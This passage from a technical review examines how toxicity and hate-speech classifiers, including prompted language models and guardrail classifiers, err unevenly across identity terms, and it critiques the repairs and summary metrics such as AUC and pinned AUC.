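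| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Blindness and strong pairing almost eliminated the gap on the training terms but barely changed it on the held-out ones. Even the strongest pairing reduced the held-out gap by only 16%. Pairing that used only harmless comments left the held-out gap slightly larger, at 0.095. Each figure averages ten training runs, but without the spread between runs, it's hard to know whether the small differences are real.

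The repairs don't carry over to unlisted terms because they act on particular words. Blindness replaces only listed words, so the classifier treats an unlisted word much as before. Pairing raised the average cosine similarity between the word vectors of identity terms from 0.25 to 0.87, but its penalty doesn't directly make an unlisted term's vector more like the others.

Blindness can create a new difference between listed and unlisted terms. After this repair, "Some people are" scored 0.61 when completed with "gay", "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim", but 0.16 with "Christian", a held-out term. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would now flag "Some people are straight", which scored 0.02 before the repair. The strongest pairing gave all five sentences a score of 0.13 or 0.14.

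The gap on held-out terms was smaller from the start, probably because the random split put "gay" among the training terms. Its extreme score widens the gap for every term compared with it. Across the five sentences above, the average difference between two scores is 0.47, but it drops to 0.26 without "gay". The smaller starting gap is therefore not evidence that classifiers treat unfamiliar terms more fairly.

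The held-out terms may also have appeared in the training data. Garg and colleagues left them off the list of terms to repair, but don't describe removing the comments that contained them. The classifier had probably been trained on labelled comments about Christians, for example. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers overlook a term, which isn't quite the same as what happens when the term is absent from the training data.

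The strongest pairing also made the classifier miss more abuse. Among toxic comments with identity terms, it missed 83 that the unrepaired classifier caught, and caught only 20 that the unrepaired one missed. In 27 of the 83, whether the comment was toxic depended on the identity term, as in "That's so gay" compared with "That's so straight". A classifier trained to ignore the difference between the two words can't tell these sentences apart.

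### Methods that need no list

A method that relies on a list of identity terms can lose its benefit when the list omits important ones. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested an earlier method that makes BERT rely less on about two dozen listed identity terms. They trained BERT with this method to detect misogynistic tweets, with and without "woman" and "women" on the list, and tested it on template sentences about women. Their main measure, the AUC among sentences with the same term, averaged over terms, was 71.0% for ordinary BERT, 78.1% with the full list and 68.6% without the two words. Omitting the two words eliminated the full list's benefit, but the drop below ordinary BERT may be due to chance because the method's results varied widely between training runs.

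Their own method needs no list. It uses attention, the process by which a language model mixes information from the whole text into each token's vector. At each layer, a token's new vector is a weighted combination of information from all the tokens, and the weights add up to 1. If "girl" gives nearly all its weight to itself, its new vector carries little information about the sentence around it. Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its weights:

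H = −Σ a log a

Here a stands for each weight in turn. In a text of four tokens, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17, and four equal weights have the maximum of 1.39. (The method averages and rescales the weights first, which brings these values closer together.) Entropy-based attention regularization rewards high entropy during training:

total loss = ordinary loss − α × Σ H_layer

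H_layer is the average entropy of the tokens in a layer, and α sets the strength of the reward. The reward makes the model use more context for every token, including those not on any list.

On the English templates about women, the AUC rose from 71.0% to 80.1%, and it improved for all 12 terms. On Italian templates, it rose only from 47.3% to 48.6%, which is still worse than guessing. In a third test, with Dixon's 50 identity terms, it rose from 69.4% to 74.3%.

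The third test also shows that a classifier can have a higher AUC but a poor threshold. The published F1 scores imply that the new method flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless template sentences, compared with about a quarter for ordinary BERT. It also caught nearly all the hateful ones, while ordinary BERT caught about a third. One possible reason is that 88% of the training tweets were hateful, although the team weighted the two classes to offset this.

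Attanasio and colleagues didn't report separate results for terms absent from the training data. The third test used only 5,082 training tweets, so some of the 50 terms, such as "taoist", may well have been missing, but the average doesn't show how the classifier did on them. The method could plausibly help with unseen neutral terms, because it makes the classifier depend less on any one word. For the same reason, it could make the classifier more likely to miss an unseen slur in a mild sentence.

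Developers can also use the entropy values to find words on which a classifier relies too heavily. These words appeared in 4.7% of texts on average, compared with 32.5% for the most frequent words, and many occurred almost only in hateful texts. Attanasio and colleagues ignored words found in 1% of texts or fewer, so their lists can't reveal problems with rare terms.

A comment's subjectivity may also help a classifier judge whether it is toxic. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, noticed that the harmless comments BERT wrongly flagged, such as "men and women are segregated in mosques", tended to be more factual than the toxic comments it caught. A classifier that used only the text and a subjectivity score needed no list of identity terms, but it did consistently worse than one that also checked for 25 such terms.

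### Training on some groups and testing on others

A classifier may also have to handle a whole target group that its training data leaves out. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, combined four datasets and built a separate collection of texts for each of ten groups. They kept the proportion of hateful texts at 30%, trained a DistilBERT classifier on each group's texts, and tested each classifier on all ten groups. The table gives F1 scores for hateful texts in percent. The averages are calculated from the published results.

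| Training group | Training texts | Same group | Average of the other nine | Best other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 27,960 | 70.1 | 45.7 | Men (58.6) |
| Black people | 17,664 | 78.2 | 34.5 | White people (49.3) |
| Muslims and Arabs | 13,712 | 77.0 | 39.1 | Jews (57.3) |
| LGBTQ+ people | 10,544 | 72.4 | 21.4 | Men (32.4) |
| Asian people | 7,968 | 71.5 | 34.9 | Latinx people (49.9) |
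| Latinx people | 7,016 | 68.2 | 33.5 | White people (48.0) |
| Jews | 5,080 | 79.9 | 21.0 | Christians (35.0) |
| White people | 2,328 | 70.6 | 26.1 | Black people (36.9) |
| Men | 1,832 | 47.2 | 32.7 | LGBTQ+ people (45.5) |
| Christians | 1,816 | 52.1 | 27.4 | Jews (40.5) |

The average F1 score is 69 when a classifier is tested on the group it was trained on, and 32 when it is tested on other groups. Flagging 30% of texts at random would score 30, and flagging everything would score 46. Many of the errors must be hateful texts that the classifiers failed to flag. For example, the classifier trained on hate against Jews scored 14.3 on hate against women. Unless the texts it flagged were hateful less often than texts picked at random, it missed more than 90% of the hateful ones.

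Outside its own training group, each of the ten classifiers scored highest on a group in the same broad category (race and ethnicity, religion, or gender and sexuality). Yoder and colleagues also trained classifiers on whole categories. The one trained on race and ethnicity scored 73.7 on religion but 41.8 on gender and sexuality. The 73.7 may overstate transfer between categories, because texts that fit two categories went into both collections, and people often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group. A group's category affected transfer more than whether the group is socially dominant or marginalized.

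Hateful texts use different words about different groups, which helps explain these results. Typical words include "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier trained on hate against women is unlikely to learn that "oven" can be part of a threat. When a group is missing from the training data, the hateful uses of words that appear around its name may be missing too.

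The amount of training data may also matter. Yoder and colleagues doubt that it had much effect, but classifiers trained on more texts tended to score higher on average on other groups (rank correlation 0.62, just short of conventional statistical significance). The classifier trained on texts about women did better on hate against men (58.6) than the one trained on texts about men (47.2), which had about a fifteenth as much data. Size can't be the only factor, though, because the classifier trained on more than 10,000 texts about LGBTQ+ people did almost as badly on other groups as any.

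### Words known in another sense

When a word has several senses, its toxic share mixes them. "Black", for instance, often refers to a colour. Suppose 1,000 training comments contain the word, and that 5% of the 700 about colours and 25% of the 300 about people are toxic. The overall toxic share is 11%, which looks unremarkable and hides the higher share in the comments about people. Multiple senses also complicate tests that swap terms, because "a black car" can't sensibly become "a Muslim car".

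Chatbots also seem to have trouble with such words. In the HolisticBias study, Meta's BlenderBot 2.0 rarely gave confused replies to descriptors that were common in its pretraining data. The exceptions included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which name sexualities or relationship styles but have other common meanings.

Slurs can be harmless in some uses, as with the queer slang mentioned earlier. Attanasio and colleagues cite tweets that contain insults but aren't hateful, including a self-deprecating joke and a quoted song lyric. Ordinary BERT flagged these tweets, but their method didn't flag them because it took more account of the context.

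The effect of changes in meaning over time is hard to measure. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognizing harmless ones. They suggest that models rely on older meanings, such as "gammon" for ham. But the share of hateful posts also fell, which could also have affected the scores. One model labeled every post harmless, and its scores on harmless posts imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

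This change alone can lower F1. The researchers illustrate the decline with mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Yet the published scores imply that in both years it caught about 49% of hateful posts and flagged about 44% of harmless ones. GPT-4o, the best model in the test, also caught the same share of hateful posts in both years, about 81%. The decline in F1 is therefore poor evidence that changing language made these two models miss more hate.

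Stronger evidence comes from Chinese slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 974 expressions that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. "Android", for example, can insult people of supposedly low status, and "country girl" can insult feminists. The team sorted the terms by whether the language model Qwen2.5-7B already recognized them, then tested classifiers on 490 toxic sentences containing them. The table shows the percentage of these sentences that each classifier detected.

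| Classifier | Terms known to Qwen2.5-7B | Terms unknown to it |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained with web search | 91.7% | 94.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B missed 29% of the sentences with familiar terms and 48% of those with unfamiliar terms. The models from other companies did about equally well on both sets, so the unfamiliar terms don't seem to be harder in themselves, and unfamiliarity probably caused most of the extra misses. Perspective missed 94% of all the sentences, although it correctly classified 74% of a set of ordinary Chinese texts.

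Training on other new terms helped a great deal. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,595 examples, including 484 toxic sentences with terms from their collection. These and the 490 test sentences add up to 974, so apparently none of the test terms appeared in the further training. Even without web search, the model then caught 85.2% of the sentences with unknown terms, up from 52.4%.

The model without search didn't necessarily learn what the terms meant. One expression, literally "ice deep underground", sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". The model correctly called a sentence containing it toxic, but explained the term as an insult for emotionally cold people. It may have learned to treat odd expressions as signs of toxicity, which could lead to more false positives on harmless slang. The published comparison of the versions with and without search covers only toxic sentences,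 so it can't measure false positives.

When the model could look up unfamiliar expressions through web search, it caught 94.1% of the sentences with unknown terms and wrongly flagged only about 2 of 134 harmless sentences with new expressions. It still made some mistakes with context. In one case, it identified "little fairy" as an insult but classified the sentence as harmless because the surrounding words were playful.

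The test probably makes search look more useful than it would be in practice. A term entered the collection only if the top Google results showed its toxic meaning, so the test left out slurs too new or obscure for anyone to have explained online. A language model wrote the example sentences, which may give clearer clues than real posts. Many of the terms are euphemisms for sex or crime and don't refer to groups of people, so the detection rates for new slurs alone could be quite different.

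## Language models prompted to classify text

A developer can turn a general language model into a bias classifier by writing an instruction, for example to label each post "hateful" or "non-hateful". This doesn't require a training set of thousands of labelled texts, so errors on an identity term such as "bisexual" can't be caused by how often the term appears in such a set or what share of those examples are labelled toxic.

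Term frequency can still have an effect through the model's pretraining data and its later training. After pretraining, companies train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often using examples paired with approved responses. The share of a term's examples that call for a refusal can then act somewhat like the share labeled toxic in a classifier's training data. If most examples with the word "Muslim" called for a refusal, the model could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm. Companies rarely publish the data from either stage, so outsiders have to compare a model's errors with term counts from public text, or change only the identity term in a sentence and see whether the label changes.

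### The same sentences about seven groups

*HateCheck* (2020) introduced a test set of the same name, with 3,728 short English cases, to find weaknesses in hate speech classifiers that overall scores can miss. The cases test 29 functions, such as handling misspelled abuse or hate speech quoted by people who object to it. Most come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. One BERT classifier in the study correctly classified 34.9% of the cases about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups.

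Wang and Song, in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck in September 2026 to test four models from Chinese developers. They focused on the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups with the same label, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. The prompt named the task and the two labels but didn't define hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole of HateCheck. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts left unflagged.)

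To isolate the effect of the identity term, the two researchers calculated each group's excess error within templates:

Δ_g = average over templates of (e_tg − average of e_th over the other six groups)

Here e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise, and h stands for each of the other groups. Suppose a model misses 3 of 10 hateful templates for women, two of them only for women and the third for all seven groups, and makes no other errors. The first two templates contribute 1 each, and the third contributes 0 because the model misses it for every group. The excess for women is 2/10, or 20 percentage points, and each of the other groups has an excess of −3.3 points. The seven values always add up to zero, so they measure how unevenly the errors are spread across groups but not how many there are.

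| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates missed for women (of 325) | Excess misses for women (points) | Hateful templates where the label changed with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 30 | 8.3 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 16 | 4.4 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9% |

The published figures imply that Hy4 missed 48 hateful sentences in these templates, of which 30 were about women, 15 about immigrants and 3 about the other five groups combined. The excess for women is clearly above zero for every model except MiniMax.

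Hy4 missed 32 sentences about women on the whole of HateCheck. Nine of them had altered spelling, and the model tended to miss a sentence and its respelled versions together. Because the errors aren't all independent, the uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval for Hy4 of 5.4 to 11.2 points.

### More misses on a very common word

Unfamiliarity with the word "women" can't explain the four models' misses for that group. If more pretraining text about a group led to fewer errors, women should have had some of the fewest misses. In the corpora that *ROBBIE* examined, "female" appears in about three times as many documents as "muslim" and nearly twelve times as many as "transgender". The published lists don't include "women", but 26.6% of the documents from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, contain "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". These aren't the models' training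 corpora, but any large collection of English text will mention women far more often than trans people. In Shah's results, a trained classifier also had only middling accuracy for women, the group with the most training texts.

This is evidence against a simple link between frequency and accuracy, but only one of the seven groups stands out strongly. A weaker effect could exist among the other six, but Hy4 made too few errors on most of them to show it.

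Wang and Song asked the models for a short reason with every label, and these reasons suggest a different explanation, that the models sometimes treat hostility toward women as personal rather than directed at a group. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women. In 22 of them, it described the hostility as personal or as not targeting a group, but mentioned protected status in its reason for another group in the same template. DeepSeek showed this contrast in 9 of 16 templates.

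A model's stated reason may not reflect how it chose the label. The researchers also sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases. One phrase that counted as personal was "toward a woman", apparently with no equivalent for Muslims or immigrants, which could exaggerate the contrast.

High frequency might even contribute to the misses. People often use "woman" and "women" in complaints about particular individuals, so the words are a weak sign that a text attacks a group. "Trans people" is rarer and draws attention to the trait. If this guess is right, models should also miss hostility towards "men", which HateCheck doesn't test, and should miss less abuse when a text uses a less common term for women.

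To test whether the models just needed a definition of hate speech, Wang and Song also gave them HateCheck's, which lists sex among the protected traits. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that the definition didn't help, which is a little too strong. DeepSeek missed 9 templates for women with the definition and 16 without it, so the definition may have had a modest effect that the test was too small to confirm.

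The definition, which doesn't mention immigration status, clearly raised Hy4's excess for immigrants, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. A single line in the prompt can therefore change the error rate on a term by several points, even though the term's frequency in the training data stays the same.

The models didn't consistently exclude personal abuse from hate speech. All four wrongly flagged the same 24 insults and threats against individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these as non-hateful because they don't target a protected group. The models seem to apply a broad definition of hate speech in general and a narrower one for women.

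### Why most false positive gaps disappear

GLM-5.3-Flash, which flagged harmless statements about Black people unusually often, had a smaller gap when only the identity term varied because the full set of harmless sentences differs between groups. HateCheck has 81 templates with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use in a friendly way, and 30 with words that are slurs only in another sense, but both kinds exist only for some groups. Of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people, 8 contained reclaimed slurs.

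An invented example shows how this creates a gap. Suppose a model flags 2% of ordinary harmless sentences about any group and 40% of sentences with reclaimed slurs. If one group has 100 ordinary sentences and 25 with reclaimed slurs, the model flags 12 of the 125, or 9.6%. If another group has only ordinary sentences, the model flags 2%. The gap comes entirely from the sentences with slurs, and swapping one group's name for the other's in an ordinary sentence would not change how often the model flags it.

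On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share, GLM's remaining excess of false positives for Black people is only three or four sentences, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8 points. The other gaps in false positives also mostly shrank towards zero, but the gap in misses for women remained when the wording was the same.

The full comparison still describes a real problem, because people who reclaim slurs online may have their posts removed. But the problem comes from how the classifier handles slurs, not from the word "Black" itself. The shared harmless templates may also be too easy to reveal much, since a model that makes almost no errors can't have large gaps in error rates between groups.

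Some false positives do not depend on which group a text names. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups.

### Much larger gaps on real posts

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested models on real posts from HateXplain. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the dataset's official definitions and had it label 500 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They counted a false positive whenever the model labeled a post hate speech but the human label was offensive or normal, so some false positives may be crude insults rather than harmless remarks.

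The two researchers then used a method called LEDGER to add ten rules to the prompt. A larger model analyzes the classifier's mistakes on 480 labelled posts and writes rules for exceptions and for violations. The classifier checks the exceptions first and cites the rule behind each decision. These citations make it possible to keep the reliable rules, revise those that cause new errors and delete those that are never used. The rules therefore depend on a small amount of labelled data, and the method can learn little about a group with only a few posts among the 480.

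The table shows false positives for the eight groups, using the dataset's names for them. GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Gemini counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Non-hateful posts | Gemini, policy only | Gemini, with learned rules | GLM-5.2, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 23 | 14 (61%) | 8 (35%) | 70% |
| Islam | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) | 79% |
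| Homosexual | 29 | 9 (31%) | 0 | 48% |
| Jewish | 11 | 9 (82%) | 7 (64%) | 73% |
| Women | 29 | 4 (14%) | 0 | 28% |
| Refugee | 17 | 4 (24%) | 0 | 47% |
| Arab | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0 | 50% |
| Caucasian | 9 | 4 (44%) | 2 (22%) | 67% |

With the learned rules, Gemini's overall false positive rate on the 137 posts that mention these groups fell from 40.9% to 16.8%. Its F1 score for hate speech rose from 72.0 to 77.4, so it didn't simply stop flagging posts.

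The rates for single groups are very rough, since one post changes the rate for Arabs by 25 percentage points and the rate for Caucasians by 11. The group results with learned rules add up to 21 false positives, but the overall rate implies 23, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.

The rules don't always reduce false positives. On a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, the model mostly erred by missing implied hostility, so LEDGER wrote more rules for catching violations. Overall accuracy improved, but false positives rose from 2 to 5 of the 27 non-hateful posts that mentioned the groups tracked there.

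With the policy alone, both Gemini and GLM-5.2 had their lowest false positive rate for women. In HateCheck, women had the most misses. Both results would make sense if models have a higher threshold for labelling hostility towards women as hate speech, since that would cause more misses and fewer false positives. Poor knowledge of a word would more likely increase both kinds of error. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models.

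Gemini's false positive rates for women and Jewish people differ by 68 points, while the largest excess in Wang and Song's study is 8.3 points. The results don't really conflict. HateCheck sentences are short and clear, and the models made so few errors on them that the gaps could hardly be large. Real posts that mention Jewish people may differ from posts that mention women in tone, slang and topic, so the gap may reflect those differences as well as the term itself. HateXplain also separates hate speech from merely offensive language, and people often disagree about that distinction.

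The choice of models probably matters less. GLM-5.2 classified 55% of the non-hateful HateXplain posts as hate speech, while GLM-5.3-Flash, from the same family, flagged at most 10.4% of the harmless HateCheck sentences about any one group.

A test that swaps the group names in real posts could help separate these effects. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to veiled hate speech, including tweets from American extremist groups. They replace the group in a sentence with a placeholder, ask the model how likely the sentence is to be hateful, and ask again with each group's name. The variance of the resulting changes in probability measures how unevenly the model treats the groups. In their illustration, the same sentence gets a probability of 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants, a variance of about 0.006. All three probabilities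 are above 0.5, so a test that compares only labels could miss the difference.

The proposed remedy is less convincing than the measure. If the scores vary too much, a second prompt presents all the versions together and instructs the model to give them nearly equal probabilities. Lower variance afterwards shows that the model followed the instruction, but it's weak evidence that the shared score is right.

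### Harmless mentions and dedicated safety classifiers

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six older open models on about 200 texts from each of seven safety datasets. The ToxiGen sample contains roughly equal numbers of harmless and toxic statements about groups, according to human ratings.

| Model | Harmless ToxiGen statements flagged | Toxic ToxiGen statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% |
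| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama and Mistral flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo failed to flag a demand to keep disabled children out of public schools.

The developers of these models all relied heavily on web text, in which common identity terms probably have broadly similar frequencies, so differences in term frequency can hardly explain false positive rates that range from 1% to 94%. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on worked reasoning, provides more direct evidence. Across all seven datasets, it flagged 16.5% of harmless texts, compared with 84.8% for Meta's own tuned version. The two models share the same pretraining, so the difference must come from their later training or from the reasoning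 that DeepSeek's model does before it answers.

The labeling of the answer options also affects the results. In the standard prompt, option A was to flag the text and option B was not to. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false positive rate on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%. These comparisons concern how often a model flags texts overall. A term's frequency in the pretraining data could still affect which terms cause the most errors, but Hu doesn't give results for separate groups.

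Hu also tested four dedicated safety classifiers, or guardrails. The table gives averages over six of the datasets, leaving out one about moral judgments.

| System | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |

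Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis all flagged fewer harmless texts than the average general model, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma missed far more of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, which explains some of its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the test datasets of the same names.

These averages include requests for dangerous information and attempts to trick chatbots, so they don't show how well the dedicated classifiers handle harmless mentions of identity terms. A low average can also hide differences between terms. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged a larger share of sentences with transgender mentions than of sentences with cisgender mentions.

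### Comparing errors with pretraining counts

A direct test of the effect of pretraining frequency would compare a model's errors on each term with the term's count in the model's own pretraining data. *ROBBIE* counted hundreds of identity terms in two web collections (one of them Common Crawl), English Wikipedia and the discussion site Hacker News. "Christian" was the most common religious term, appearing in 3.35% of documents, while "hindu" and "buddhist" each appeared in less than 0.4%. *ROBBIE* then compared the spread of these percentages with published bias scores for two chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2.0.

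| Type of trait | Spread of term frequencies (standard deviation, points) | DialoGPT bias score | BlenderBot 2.0 bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 0.55 | 2.61 | 7.47 |
| Religion | 0.73 | 2.20 | 5.40 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.14 | 3.09 | 5.78 |
| Age | 2.54 | 2.31 | 4.28 |

They found no strong relation between spread and bias. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0 for DialoGPT and −0.8 for BlenderBot. With only four types of trait, a correlation at least as strong as BlenderBot's, in either direction, would occur by chance a third of the time.

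This comparison couldn't have settled the question. The bias scores came from an earlier study, and the two chatbots were trained on different text from the four corpora, so a term that is common in Common Crawl may have been rare in the chatbots' training data. The comparison also treats each type of trait as a whole, so it can't show whether "genderqueer" is associated with more bias than "female". The scores measure bias in the chatbots' replies, which may have little to do with how well a model classifies text.

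*ROBBIE* also reports results for single terms, again for text that models wrote. Five models continued sentences such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", and a classifier judged how negatively each continuation portrayed the person. Among religious terms, "Bahá'í" had the lowest rate of negative continuations in four of the five models, though it isn't one of the ten most common religious terms in the corpora. "Black" is the second most common racial or ethnic term, though many of its uses refer to the colour, and it had one of the five highest rates among such terms in four of the models. So models don't always write more negatively about people described by rarer terms.

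Newer work comes closer to matching a model with its own data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a medical language model together with the hospital notes on which it trained. For each word, it compares the frequency in notes about one group of patients with the frequency in notes about a reference group:

Δ_C = f(word, group) − f(word, reference group)

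Here f is the number of occurrences per 10,000 tokens. For example, if "agitated" occurs 6 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about one group and 4 times in notes about the reference group, the difference is +2. In the audit, the result counts as a reflection of the data if the model also gives the word a higher probability for the first group, and as a contradiction if the model gives it a lower one.

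Researchers could adapt this method to toxicity scores and identity terms, but comparing only the direction of a difference is crude. Two unrelated differences would have the same direction about half the time, and a model that turned a small difference in the notes into a large one would still count as merely reflecting them.

Term counts are now feasible even in large pretraining corpora. *Data Caricatures* (2025) used 20 processor cores to search 12 open corpora, totaling more than 16 terabytes of compressed text, for African American Language. OLMo 2 would suit a study of prompted classification because its developers publish its training data and Hu has released the model's answer to every test item. However, the ToxiGen sample is too small for a study of false positives, since OLMo flagged only about one of the 100 harmless statements.

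Even a close match between counts and errors would only be a correlation. Testing whether the counts cause the errors requires changing the pretraining data and retraining, which is far too expensive with a large model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using small models trained on a small corpus as a cheaper substitute. It finds that this corpus shares some imbalances with BERT's pretraining data. In both, Christian terms dominate and Jewish terms barely appear, although BERT's data has much more about Black people and Muslims. With these small models, a researcher could remove half the texts that mention a group, retrain, and measure how the errors on that group change.

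## What a single overall score hides

Suppose a test set has 10,000 texts. A classifier correctly classifies 95% of the 9,800 texts with common identity terms, but only 60% of the 200 texts with rare ones. That is 9,310 + 120 = 9,430 correct texts, so its overall accuracy is 94.3%. If its accuracy on the rare terms falls to 40%, its overall accuracy falls only to 93.9%.

A developer could easily dismiss a drop that small as chance, because a sample of 10,000 texts has a margin of error of about 0.45 percentage points at this accuracy. The developer might even prefer the worse classifier if it got 95.5% of the common terms right instead of 95%, because its overall accuracy would then be 94.4%, slightly higher than before the drop.

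Each term affects overall accuracy in proportion to its share of the test texts:

overall accuracy = Σ (n_t / n) × a_t

Here n_t is the number of test texts with term t, n is the total number of test texts, and a_t is the accuracy on texts with term t. The rare terms make up 2% of the texts, so a 20-point fall in accuracy on them lowers the overall score by 0.4 points. Test sets often come from the same source as the training data, so the terms with the fewest training examples usually also have the fewest test examples and count least in the overall score.

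### Averaging over texts, over terms, or taking the worst term

Averaging over terms gives every term the same weight, however many texts contain it. Suppose the common texts cover 10 terms with 980 texts each, and the rare ones cover 40 terms with 5 texts each. If all the rare terms have the same accuracy, the results are:

| Summary | Rare terms at 60% | Rare terms at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over texts | 94.3% | 93.9% |
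| Average over terms | 67% | 51% |
| Worst term | 60% | 40% |

The average over terms has a margin of error of about 5 points here, but a fall of 16 points is still clear. However, the average depends on the list of terms, so adding more rare terms would lower it even if the classifier didn't change.

Accuracy on the worst-scoring term is a much less reliable measure when some terms have only five texts. If the classifier's true accuracy were 60% on each of the 40 rare terms, there would still be a 97% chance that it would score 20% or less on at least one of them by bad luck.

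Whether a fix looks worthwhile can depend on which summary figure is used. Shah and colleagues published all three figures for their original classifier and for the version that estimates whether each word is hateful in context.

| Summary | Original | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| All test texts | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average over 15 target groups | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Worst group | 0.41 | 0.56 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would reject the repair. On HateXplain, overall accuracy also fell, from 0.77 to 0.76, while the average over six groups rose from 0.66 to 0.72.

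The lower overall score on the 15-group dataset may also reflect a real decline in performance. The groups' average accuracy, weighted by their number of training texts, still rises from about 0.75 to 0.77. The overall loss therefore probably comes from harmless texts, which have no target group in this dataset. The repaired classifier may flag more of them, and no group's figure would include those errors.

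### Why a good AUC can hide a shift in scores

AUC measures only whether toxic texts score above harmless ones. If a classifier adds the same amount to every score in a group, the order within the group stays the same, and so does the group's AUC.

Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The classifier gives comments with "short" much higher scores, toxic or not. The AUC is 0.93 within each group, but only 0.79 when the groups are combined.

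A smaller invented example makes it possible to check every pair:

| Term | Scores of toxic comments | Scores of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| short | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 |

"Tall" and "short" each have an AUC of 1, because each term's toxic comments score above its harmless ones. Across both terms, there are 16 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. Four pairs are in the wrong order, because both toxic comments with "tall" score below both harmless comments with "short". The combined AUC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. A threshold low enough to catch both toxic comments with "tall" also flags both harmless comments with "short".

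A low combined AUC can be a sign of a problem with an identity term, but it doesn't show which term is affected. It could also be low because the classifier is poor at its task overall.

### Pinned AUC and its flaw

To find the affected term, Dixon's team proposed pinned AUC. For each term, they build a set in which half the comments contain the term and half are sampled from all comments, then calculate AUC on the whole set. In their simulation, pinned AUC correctly identifies "short" as the affected term, with a value of 0.79 compared with 0.84 for both "tall" and "average".

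It doesn't always do so. In the smaller example, pinned AUC is 0.81 for both "tall" and "short", because the same misordered pairs lower both values.

The same team described a more serious problem in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and the weights depend on how many of the comments with the term are toxic. In the invented example below, half the comments in the general sample are toxic, and the classifier scores comments with the term too high.

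| Source of toxic comments | Source of harmless comments | AUC | Weight if 50% of comments with the term are toxic | Weight if 80% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the term | With the term | 0.95 | 25% | 18% |
| With the term | General sample | 0.99 | 25% | 44% |
| General sample | With the term | 0.70 | 25% | 11% |
| General sample | General sample | 0.95 | 25% | 27% |

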